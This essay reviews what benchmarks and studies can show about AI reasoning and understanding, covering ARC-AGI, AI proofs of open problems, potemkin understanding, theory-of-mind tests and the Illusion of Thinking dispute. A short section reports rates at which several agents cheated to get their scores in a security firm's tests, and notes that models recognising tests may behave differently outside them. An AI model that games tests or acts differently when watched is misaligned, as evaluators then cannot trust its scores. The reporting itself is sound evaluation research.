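Rankings become less useful when the best models all score nearly full marks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. In September 2026, the first-place system on SWE-bench Verified had solved only four more problems than the third-place system. Even a perfect ranking could not show that a model can reason, because the top model may only be the best of several that reason badly.

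### How often agents cheat

Some agents get their score by cheating, and how often they do so varies enormously. The security company Gray Swan (December 2026), in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published these rates from its own tests, which covered 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
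| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so the rates do not show how often these models cheat on other benchmarks. But the rates differ so much that, unless someone checks how each agent got its score, the same score can be good evidence of ability for one agent and almost no evidence for another. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, which makes its test behaviour weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

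### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. A chess program can beat every human at chess and be unable to play anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had.

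His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape or to drop loose squares to the bottom. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so general knowledge does not help much.

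The second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept this format but made the puzzles harder for machines. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Astra's results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and ARC Prize, which runs the tests, verified them.

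A system cannot score 95.8 percent on puzzles like these with one fixed trick, and it is unlikely to have remembered the answers as long as the test puzzles stay private. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can infer unfamiliar rules of this type. The score is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, which depends on how much practice a system needed. On his definition, a system that needed ten practice puzzles is more intelligent than one that needed a million to reach the same score. The format has been public for years and developers can generate practice puzzles in any quantity, and outsiders do not know how many Astra had.

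ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later the scores were very different. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

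| Model | Test setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | Standard | under 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Changing the setup raised Astra's score on the same kind of game from 70.3 percent to 100 percent. A setup is the software between a model and a test, and it can determine, for example, how the game is presented to the model and what information it keeps between moves. If the standard setup hinders Astra, 70.3 percent understates its ability, as a history test written in difficult prose understates what a weak reader knows. If the adapted setup does part of the task for Astra, 100 percent overstates its ability, and some of the credit belongs to the engineers, much as Block credited the lookup machine's programmers with its jokes.

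The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these is true, but more tests could be. A tester could put a much weaker model into the adapted setup. If its score also rose steeply, the setup would account for much of the improvement. She could also try the setup, without changing it, on games designed after the engineers built it.

Until then, both figures measure a model together with its setup. Someone building software around Astra may care more about the 100 percent, while the 70.3 is more relevant to someone putting it into an unfamiliar system. The gap also makes it hard to say which model is better. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, and a fair comparison with Astra's perfect score would require a setup fitted to Fable 5.2 with equal care.

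### Invented languages

New puzzles may still resemble something in the training data, so Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, wrote tasks in which familiar patterns of text lead to wrong answers. The tasks tested a strong version of the "stochastic parrots" claim, that everything language models do comes from superficial regularities such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described the rules of invented languages in English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers per task from each of five systems, including GPT-4o, a Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and a Llama base model.

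In one experiment, models wrote short stories in ordinary English, in ordinary English after seeing a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, or in a new language built from those pairs. If models merely echo the prompt, the list should have had about the same effect whether or not they were told to use it. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0 percent of letter pairs in the first condition, 0.2 percent in the second and 57 percent in the third. The Llama base model hardly used the rare pairs even when told to, and its results in the last two conditions did not differ reliably.

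The hardest tasks were translations that combined 15 or more rules. In one of them, an ending that marks the past tense in one system marks the future in another, so copying the endings gives the wrong meaning. All the models came closer to the right translation than random strings. In another task, the correct answer consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with step-by-step reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and two of the other models had 0. Qwen occasionally produced a completely correct translation.

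The systems are very unlikely to have recalled the answers directly, because the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. It is hard to explain even a few exact translations by which symbols usually follow which, so the study is good evidence against the strong parrot claim, at least for the better systems. It does not show reliable ability, and the steep drop on the last task suggests that even capable models depended heavily on familiar symbols. The systems tested were also well behind the best systems of late 2026.

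Searle's man in the Chinese room also follows written rules for symbols he does not understand, but to follow them he must understand the English in which they are written. Likewise, if the models understood anything in this study, it was the English instructions. Evidence of that would still be important, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim less. They say that the models form some abstractions based on meaning, not that they understand as people do.

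### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem has no published answer to remember, and AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Open problems avoid several weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Nobody can leak the answer key, because none exists. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so an impressive style does not help and faulty reasoning cannot earn full marks by reaching the right conclusion, as it can on GSM8K. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45 percent of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI posted in October came with code in such a language. Readers have to check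 the rest. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

Blind search does not plausibly explain these proofs. The number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length, so Levesque's point about the Summation Room applies even more strongly. The systems also have not mainly been finding counterexamples to conjectures, which might require less insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

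The systems draw on techniques that people invented, as human mathematicians do. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof of it contains a completely new construction (reported by Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

Even when the answer to a problem cannot leak to a system, an idea for solving it can. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. Live Science covered the dispute that month in *"Why would you ruin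 your career?"*. If the system did receive a hint, the proof would be weaker evidence that it can find a good idea, but would still show that it can develop one into a complete proof.

The successes are also a selected sample. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model behind the 722 manuscripts received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9 percent). That is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and it shows that the system can reason mathematically, if reasoning means constructing valid arguments for new problems. We cannot infer from this how reliable the system is on an engineer's routine calculation, because the problems were not a random sample of the mathematics that people need done.

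On the behavioural view, this is about as strong as evidence of mathematical reasoning gets. Someone who makes Block's weak demand should accept it too, since neither a stored list nor a relayed answer could have produced most of these proofs. Searle would not accept it, as he would not accept any behavioural evidence.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, raised a different doubt in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that the race to solve famous ones as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

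Their complaint seems to be mainly about what mathematicians gain from a proof, but it also bears on whether the machine understands it. Famous problems were good measures of progress because people rarely solved one without developing ideas that explained much else. That may not hold for a system that can try thousands of problems in a few weeks. Lean would accept a correct proof that nobody can learn from, but such a proof would add little to mathematicians' understanding.

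A proof shows that the machine can get from the assumptions to the conclusion. People usually expect more of someone who understands a theorem, such as knowing which assumptions matter and where else the method would work. A mathematician could check for this by questioning the machine, as Turing's examiner did when he asked whether "a spring day" would do as well.

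## What success and failure mean when the test-taker is not human

A mathematician who questioned a machine about its proof would probably judge the answers as she judges a student's. Students who can explain why a theorem needs each of its assumptions can usually tell whether a given example meets them. Because examiners rely on many such regularities, an hour of questions can be enough to judge years of study. These regularities come from experience with people and may not hold for language models.

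### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a formal argument. They define an interpretation of a concept as any rule, f, that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People hold only a small set of interpretations, F_h, because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that catches all of these misunderstandings:

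if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A textbook haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose everyone who gets haikus wrong thinks either that the pattern is 5-8-5 or that any three-line poem will do. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people who know the correct pattern will reject it.

A machine could reject the same poem for a reason that would never occur to a person. If it accepted any poem with an odd number of syllables, it would turn down the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, and accept every real haiku, which has 17. It would also accept many poems that are nothing like haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, for cases where a system answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation of the concept.

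If we assumed nothing about the test-taker, no short test would work. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to sort 20 poems into haikus and others. Each correct answer rules out half of the remaining ways, so after 19 correct answers two are left, and one of them gets the last poem wrong. Every short test therefore depends on assumptions about which mistakes are likely. We know a lot about the mistakes people make, but we have to find out which ones models make.

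Random sampling does not remove the problem. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on other questions from the same source. But they doubt that the score predicts how well the model will use the concept outside the exam, an inference that is usually safe when the test-taker is a person.

### Defining a concept and using it

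To see how often this step fails, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they asked the model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under some constraint, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

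| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% (guessing: 50%) |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate on the first task so that guessing would score 1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme. The researchers describe this combination as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give".

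A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a definition is not a keystone even for people. It also objects that the study has no human scores for comparison, and that doubling makes the results look worse. The post halves all three rates, but according to the paper only the first was doubled. The other two objections are good. Some of the tasks were hard, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, and without human scores we cannot tell how much of the gap is peculiar to machines.

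The study does establish the narrower point that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could use the concept, whatever it would have shown about a person. Mancoridis and colleagues report that also requiring several correct judgements of examples helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would do that in only 35 percent of cases (0.9^10).

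They also checked whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. The classification contradicted the original answer about 32 percent of the time for GPT-4o, and less than 2 percent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step. A system with a strange but stable interpretation of a concept would give consistent answers, so inconsistency was part of the problem, at least for GPT-4o.

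A model can agree with itself and still be wrong, though. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On examples the models had themselves produced as valid, their later judgments agreed at an average of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a medical test, however, the more consistent models also repeated physician-confirmed mistakes more often. This is only a correlation across ten models, but a plausible explanation is that a model with a stable wrong belief will apply it every time.

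### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

The longest-running argument about using human tests on machines concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one such story, which Michal Kosinski gave to language models, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see what is inside, reads the label. The model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam believes is in it.

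GPT-3.5 correctly gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 percent in the first sentence and "chocolate" 99 percent in the second. In early 2023 Kosinski concluded that such models could solve these tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Within weeks, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to the story made the model fail.

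| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave to Sam believing "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

None of these gives Sam reason to conclude from the label that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes in a story where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model answered "basket" with 99 percent probability, even though Mark had moved it himself. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT passed the harder version of one story and failed the easier one. It answered correctly when asked where Natalie would look for a ring that someone had moved after she left the room, but incorrectly when she had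 stayed and could watch. These errors suggest the models had learned that such stories usually end with somebody looking in the wrong place.

Ullman argues that a failure like this should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and report 99 percent success at multiplication, because the failure shows that it has no general method. This argument holds when the altered question needs only the ability being tested. If the question also needs something else, the machine may have failed because of that instead.

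Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out what went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That is a serious gap in common sense, but a model with it could still work out what follows from a belief once it knows what the character has seen.

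### Testing people on the same stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On standard false-belief stories, including new ones written for the study, people and models both scored almost perfectly. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, as before, but the 757 people who tried them also failed half of the alterations. So a model's failure on one of those items cannot show that the model lacks a human ability, unless the people who failed also lack that ability.

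The same study includes a misleading failure and a misleading success. In one story from its faux pas test, Lisa visits Jill's new house and says that the curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in every such story the correct answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, scored above them.

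Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's low score. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might infer several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely answer but be too cautious to commit to it. Nearly all the GPT models' wrong answers were that the story did not give enough information, and only 2 of 349 were that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got everything right, which fits the third explanation and not the others. The follow-up tests also undermined LLaMA2's high score. It seems to have been biased towards answering that people didn't know things, which was always the right answer on the original test, so the bias could produce a high score without understanding.

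Kosinski had meanwhile made his own test stricter. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each task combined a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. GPT-3.5, which had seemed comparable to a nine-year-old, solved only 20 percent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds. Even a model that handled each story correctly 96 percent of the time would solve only about 72 percent of the tasks (0.96^8).

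Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) later set a harder test in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, using newly written questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks that another believes a third knows. GPT-4, by then an old model, matched adults overall and outperformed them at six levels of nesting. People run out of working memory at about that depth, so the higher score there may reflect an ability to keep track of long sentences more than insight into minds.

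Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, pass the task. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to an out-of-date photograph, which involves no one's beliefs, as they do to an out-of-date belief. The models therefore rely partly on mechanisms more general than theory of mind, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

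### Must a test that machines pass be a bad test?

According to Kosinski, either models that pass have a theory of mind or psychologists have been wrong for decades about what the test measures. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think both conclusions can be avoided. They compare false-belief stories with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal. If it looks in a mirror and touches its own forehead, it seems to recognise its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising its reflection, but the mirror test would still be just as good a test for children.

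The robot shows that the same test can be valid for one kind of test-taker and invalid for another, as Messick's and Kane's theory of validity implies. It does not show that language models are like the robot. Nobody programmed them to answer false-belief stories, and they succeed on new stories. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in a reply to Kosinski titled *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following animal researchers, who test rival explanations such as learned association one by one and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

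Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking two different questions. Most of the positive studies test whether models give the answers people give. Most of the negative ones use altered stories as evidence that models do not reach those answers the way people do. Both could be right. But if people get an altered story right and a model gets it wrong, the model has also failed to match people's answers, so someone who holds the behavioural view has as much reason as anyone else to care about alterations.

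### Changing the numbers in arithmetic problems

Researchers at Apple, led by Iman Mirzadeh, applied the same idea to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled each in 50 ways. Someone who knows how to solve a problem should be able to solve it with other numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

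These effects were small for the better models. GPT-4o scored about 95 percent on both the original and the altered problems. The researchers also emphasised how much a model's score varied among the 50 sets, with gaps of 12 points or more between the best and worst sets for some models. But if a model solves 80 percent of problems, chance alone gives its scores on sets of 100 equally hard problems a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets typically differ by about 18 points. A gap of that size is therefore not evidence of fragile reasoning.

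Irrelevant information lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding one such clause lowered models' scores by up to 65 percentage points. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason step by step, fell by 17.5 points. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a similar result for ChatGPT and concludes that language models lack robust competence in many reasoning tasks.

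Schoolchildren make this mistake too, because in school problems nearly every number is there to be used. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils used the numbers to calculate an age. Teachers were alarmed, and did not excuse the pupils on the grounds that the question was unfair. The error is just as much a reason to doubt that the models had thought about what the problem described, even though children make it too.

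The results date from 2024, and systems that prove open conjectures, as several did in 2026, cannot be depending on the particular numbers in GSM8K. But a system that solves hard problems may still be inconsistent on reworded easy ones. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer its own version. On a scale where 0 is chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given the margin of error. No one independently checked the rewritten questions, so the errors may come from the rewriting, the answering, or both, but in any case these models could not reliably make a simple change and then answer in line with it.

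### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A failure is informative only if the test-taker could have succeeded. This was the main issue in a dispute that began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models trained to reason step by step, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, puzzles they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

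The models solved small puzzles but none beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when the researchers supplied the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about the same size. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' ability to reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that a solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves and that the models had to write out every one. They could produce at most about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote a correct one.

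The table shows how fast the task grows. It assumes that each move takes about ten tokens to write, and that a model has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a list with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

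On these figures a 15-disc solution could not fit, so failure there shows nothing about reasoning. A ten-disc solution takes 1,023 moves and would fit easily, but a model that got one move in a thousand wrong would still fail nearly two times in three. Many people who know exactly how to solve the puzzle would do no better at writing out that many moves without a mistake.

Some of the other puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat, and no one may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, yet the researchers included such puzzles and scored every attempt as a failure.

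These objections do not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. It could produce many more correct moves than that in the Tower of Hanoi, which is a far more common example in textbooks and online. The models may also have relied partly on memory when writing a program for such a famous puzzle. The fairest reading is that they knew the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out reliably over many moves, and that they were much weaker on a less familiar puzzle. That is a real limitation of models from early 2025, but it is different from a general collapse of reasoning.

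### Fair comparisons

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need to distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a subject shows on one occasion. For example, image classifiers confidently assign labels such as "armadillo" to patterns that look like noise to us. But a classifier has to choose one of its labels, and cannot report that a pattern looks slightly like an armadillo without being one. When experimenters showed people such patterns and asked them to guess the machine's label from a short list, they usually guessed better than chance. The machine's error had seemed stranger than it was because people who saw only noise had not been asked to choose a label.

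Andrew Lampinen found a similar mismatch in research on grammar. An earlier study had reported that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in deeply nested sentences. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), the people in that study had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

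Millière and Rathkopf see such mistakes as a bias. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, but often forget that it can fail despite having competence. They divide the possible causes of such failures into three:

- The task may demand something extra. A model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" and still do badly when someone asks it which sentence is better English. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from using it.
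- The model may have too little room to compute. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill in what was "too big" in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars. With a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it correctly preferred "glow sticks".
- Another mechanism may interfere. The small network that learned to add numbers on a circle had already formed a general method while memorised sums were still spoiling some of its answers.

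They also describe an opposite mistake about success, which they call mechanistic chauvinism: assuming that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its method cannot be general. Like Levesque, they argue that a model can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it relies on a giant table.

Fodor reports that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, experts beat non-experts by a wider margin on the hardest questions than on the easier ones, but models scored about the same on both sets of questions. Fodor suspects that the models rely on superficial rules of thumb, but these results don't show that. Showing it would take questions on which such rules give wrong answers. The results do show that a question can be harder for people without being harder for models, so success on a question that needs deep insight from a person is weaker evidence of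 insight in a model.

Researchers can also be stricter with models than with people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that linguists often treat people's slips as irrelevant to their grammatical competence, but expect nearly perfect scores from a model before crediting it with any. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to judge animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Ullman's expectation that people would find all his altered stories trivial may be a small example.

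### Excuses that can be tested

If supporters of a model can use this defence to put every failure down to performance, no result could count against the claim that the model has the ability, and its successes would mean little as well. An admirer of Clever Hans could have said that the horse understood arithmetic but was too distracted by blinders to show it.

Some excuses for a model's failure lead to predictions. Strachan and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was too cautious, which implied that it would answer correctly if asked what was more likely. Their other two explanations implied that it would still fail. If GPT-4 had kept failing, they would have had to give up the excuse of caution. Lawsen's point about output limits implied that models would succeed when asked for a short program, although that test changed more than the length of the answer.

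A dispute over analogies is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly, and that a version of GPT-4 that could run code solved such puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible, because people can look back at the printed alphabet and hardly notice the extra demand.

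In these puzzles the solver has to see that the last letter moved forward two places and apply the same step elsewhere, so some tracking of positions is part of the analogy itself. That weakens the reply, which depends on counting being separate from analogy. One could test the reply by asking the model only to count positions in the scrambled alphabet. If the model counts well but still fails the analogies, the reply is wrong. If it counts badly, the reply gains support, though someone would still have to show that the model solves the analogies once the counting is done for it.

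Examples in a prompt may explain what the experimenter wants, but they may also help too much by teaching the answer. Lampinen's result is more convincing because the models handled deeper nesting than people were tested on. It would be less convincing if he had shown the models nearly identical sentences. Giving the same help to a much weaker model would be a useful check, both here and for the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup.

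Even a well-supported explanation for a bad score does not make the model more useful. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model's advice has little use for an ability that appears only under ideal conditions. A bad score may refute the claim that a model reasons reliably without refuting the claim that it can reason.

### Dogs, monkeys and the purpose of a rule

A researcher can decide in advance which changes to a question should affect the answer and which should not, as with the problem about Natalia's clips, instead of arguing about failures afterwards. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this for judgements about whether someone has broken a rule. One of their rules bans dogs from a restaurant to stop pets disturbing the customers.

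| Who comes in | Against the wording? | Against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Some colleagues having dinner | No | No |

A system that only checked whether the story mentioned a dog would judge the guide dog the same as the unruly dog, and the monkey the same as the colleagues. People consider both the rule's wording and its purpose. The researchers asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, how much they agreed that each character had broken the rule. They used published stories and matching new ones written after the models' training data ended. For example, a squawking parrot replaced the monkey.

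Wording and purpose both influenced every model, on the new stories as well as the old. The researchers had expected people to respond to both sets of stories in the same way, but wording mattered slightly less in the new ones. A breach of the wording raised people's agreement by 3.08 points on the old stories and 2.78 on the new, on a seven-point scale. All four models shifted in the same direction, and they could hardly have memorised an effect that nobody had predicted or published.

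The researchers then tested four newer and cheaper models with changes that should not matter. They reworded the general instructions and reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree". In earlier research, models had sometimes chosen the same number after such a reversal, even though it now meant the opposite. Here the correlation between the models' average judgements and people's stayed high, with a median of 0.91 across all the conditions and a minimum of 0.775.

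A third test gave a less clear result. People rely more on a rule's wording after a forced delay of 15 seconds than when they have to answer within 4 seconds. A model that must answer with a single token does the same amount of computation whatever the instructions say about time, so Nunes and colleagues argued that a competent model should ignore those instructions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored them, but Gemini Pro and Claude 3 did not, and all four of the newer models reacted in some way. Two of those, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, reacted as people do, which may mean that they were imitating published results. When the researchers varied the actual computation available to a later set of reasoning models, most of the models did not change their judgements significantly.

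Nunes and colleagues interpret the mixed results on time pressure rather generously. They count ignoring the instructions as mastery, and they count Claude 3's reaction as evidence against memorisation because part of it was the opposite of people's. A model that reacts to an irrelevant instruction in a new direction has not memorised the human pattern, but its reaction counts against mastery by the researchers' own standard of robustness to irrelevant changes.

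The main findings are better evidence of understanding than a single high score would be, because a model could have failed in several specific ways and did not. But they cover only four kinds of rule. One of these, a ban on vehicles in the park, is probably the most discussed example in the philosophy of law, and the new stories keep the structure of the old ones. Success also means agreeing with people, who may be wrong about a hard case. A stricter version would use invented rules with unfamiliar purposes and ask the models to say in advance which further facts would change their verdict.

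## What evidence from inside a model can settle

The restaurant stories show that a model's verdicts depend on a rule's purpose as well as its wording, but not how the model reaches them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside a model. Unlike Pfungst with his horse, they can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer, change any of them, and run the same question again.

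### What a model does, encodes and uses

*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes three grades of evidence. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does, representational evidence concerns what information its internal states encode, and mechanistic evidence concerns what those states cause. Researchers test for causes by changing the internal states and seeing whether the output changes.

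A small network trained on the board game Othello has supplied all three. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player needs to know the colours of discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained their network on lists of moves, such as "C5" or "A4", without giving it the rules or any sign that a board existed. It had to continue each list with any legal move, good or bad. After training on 20 million random games, it chose an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time in new games. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.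 When tested on games with all four openings, that copy chose an illegal move 0.02 percent of the time.

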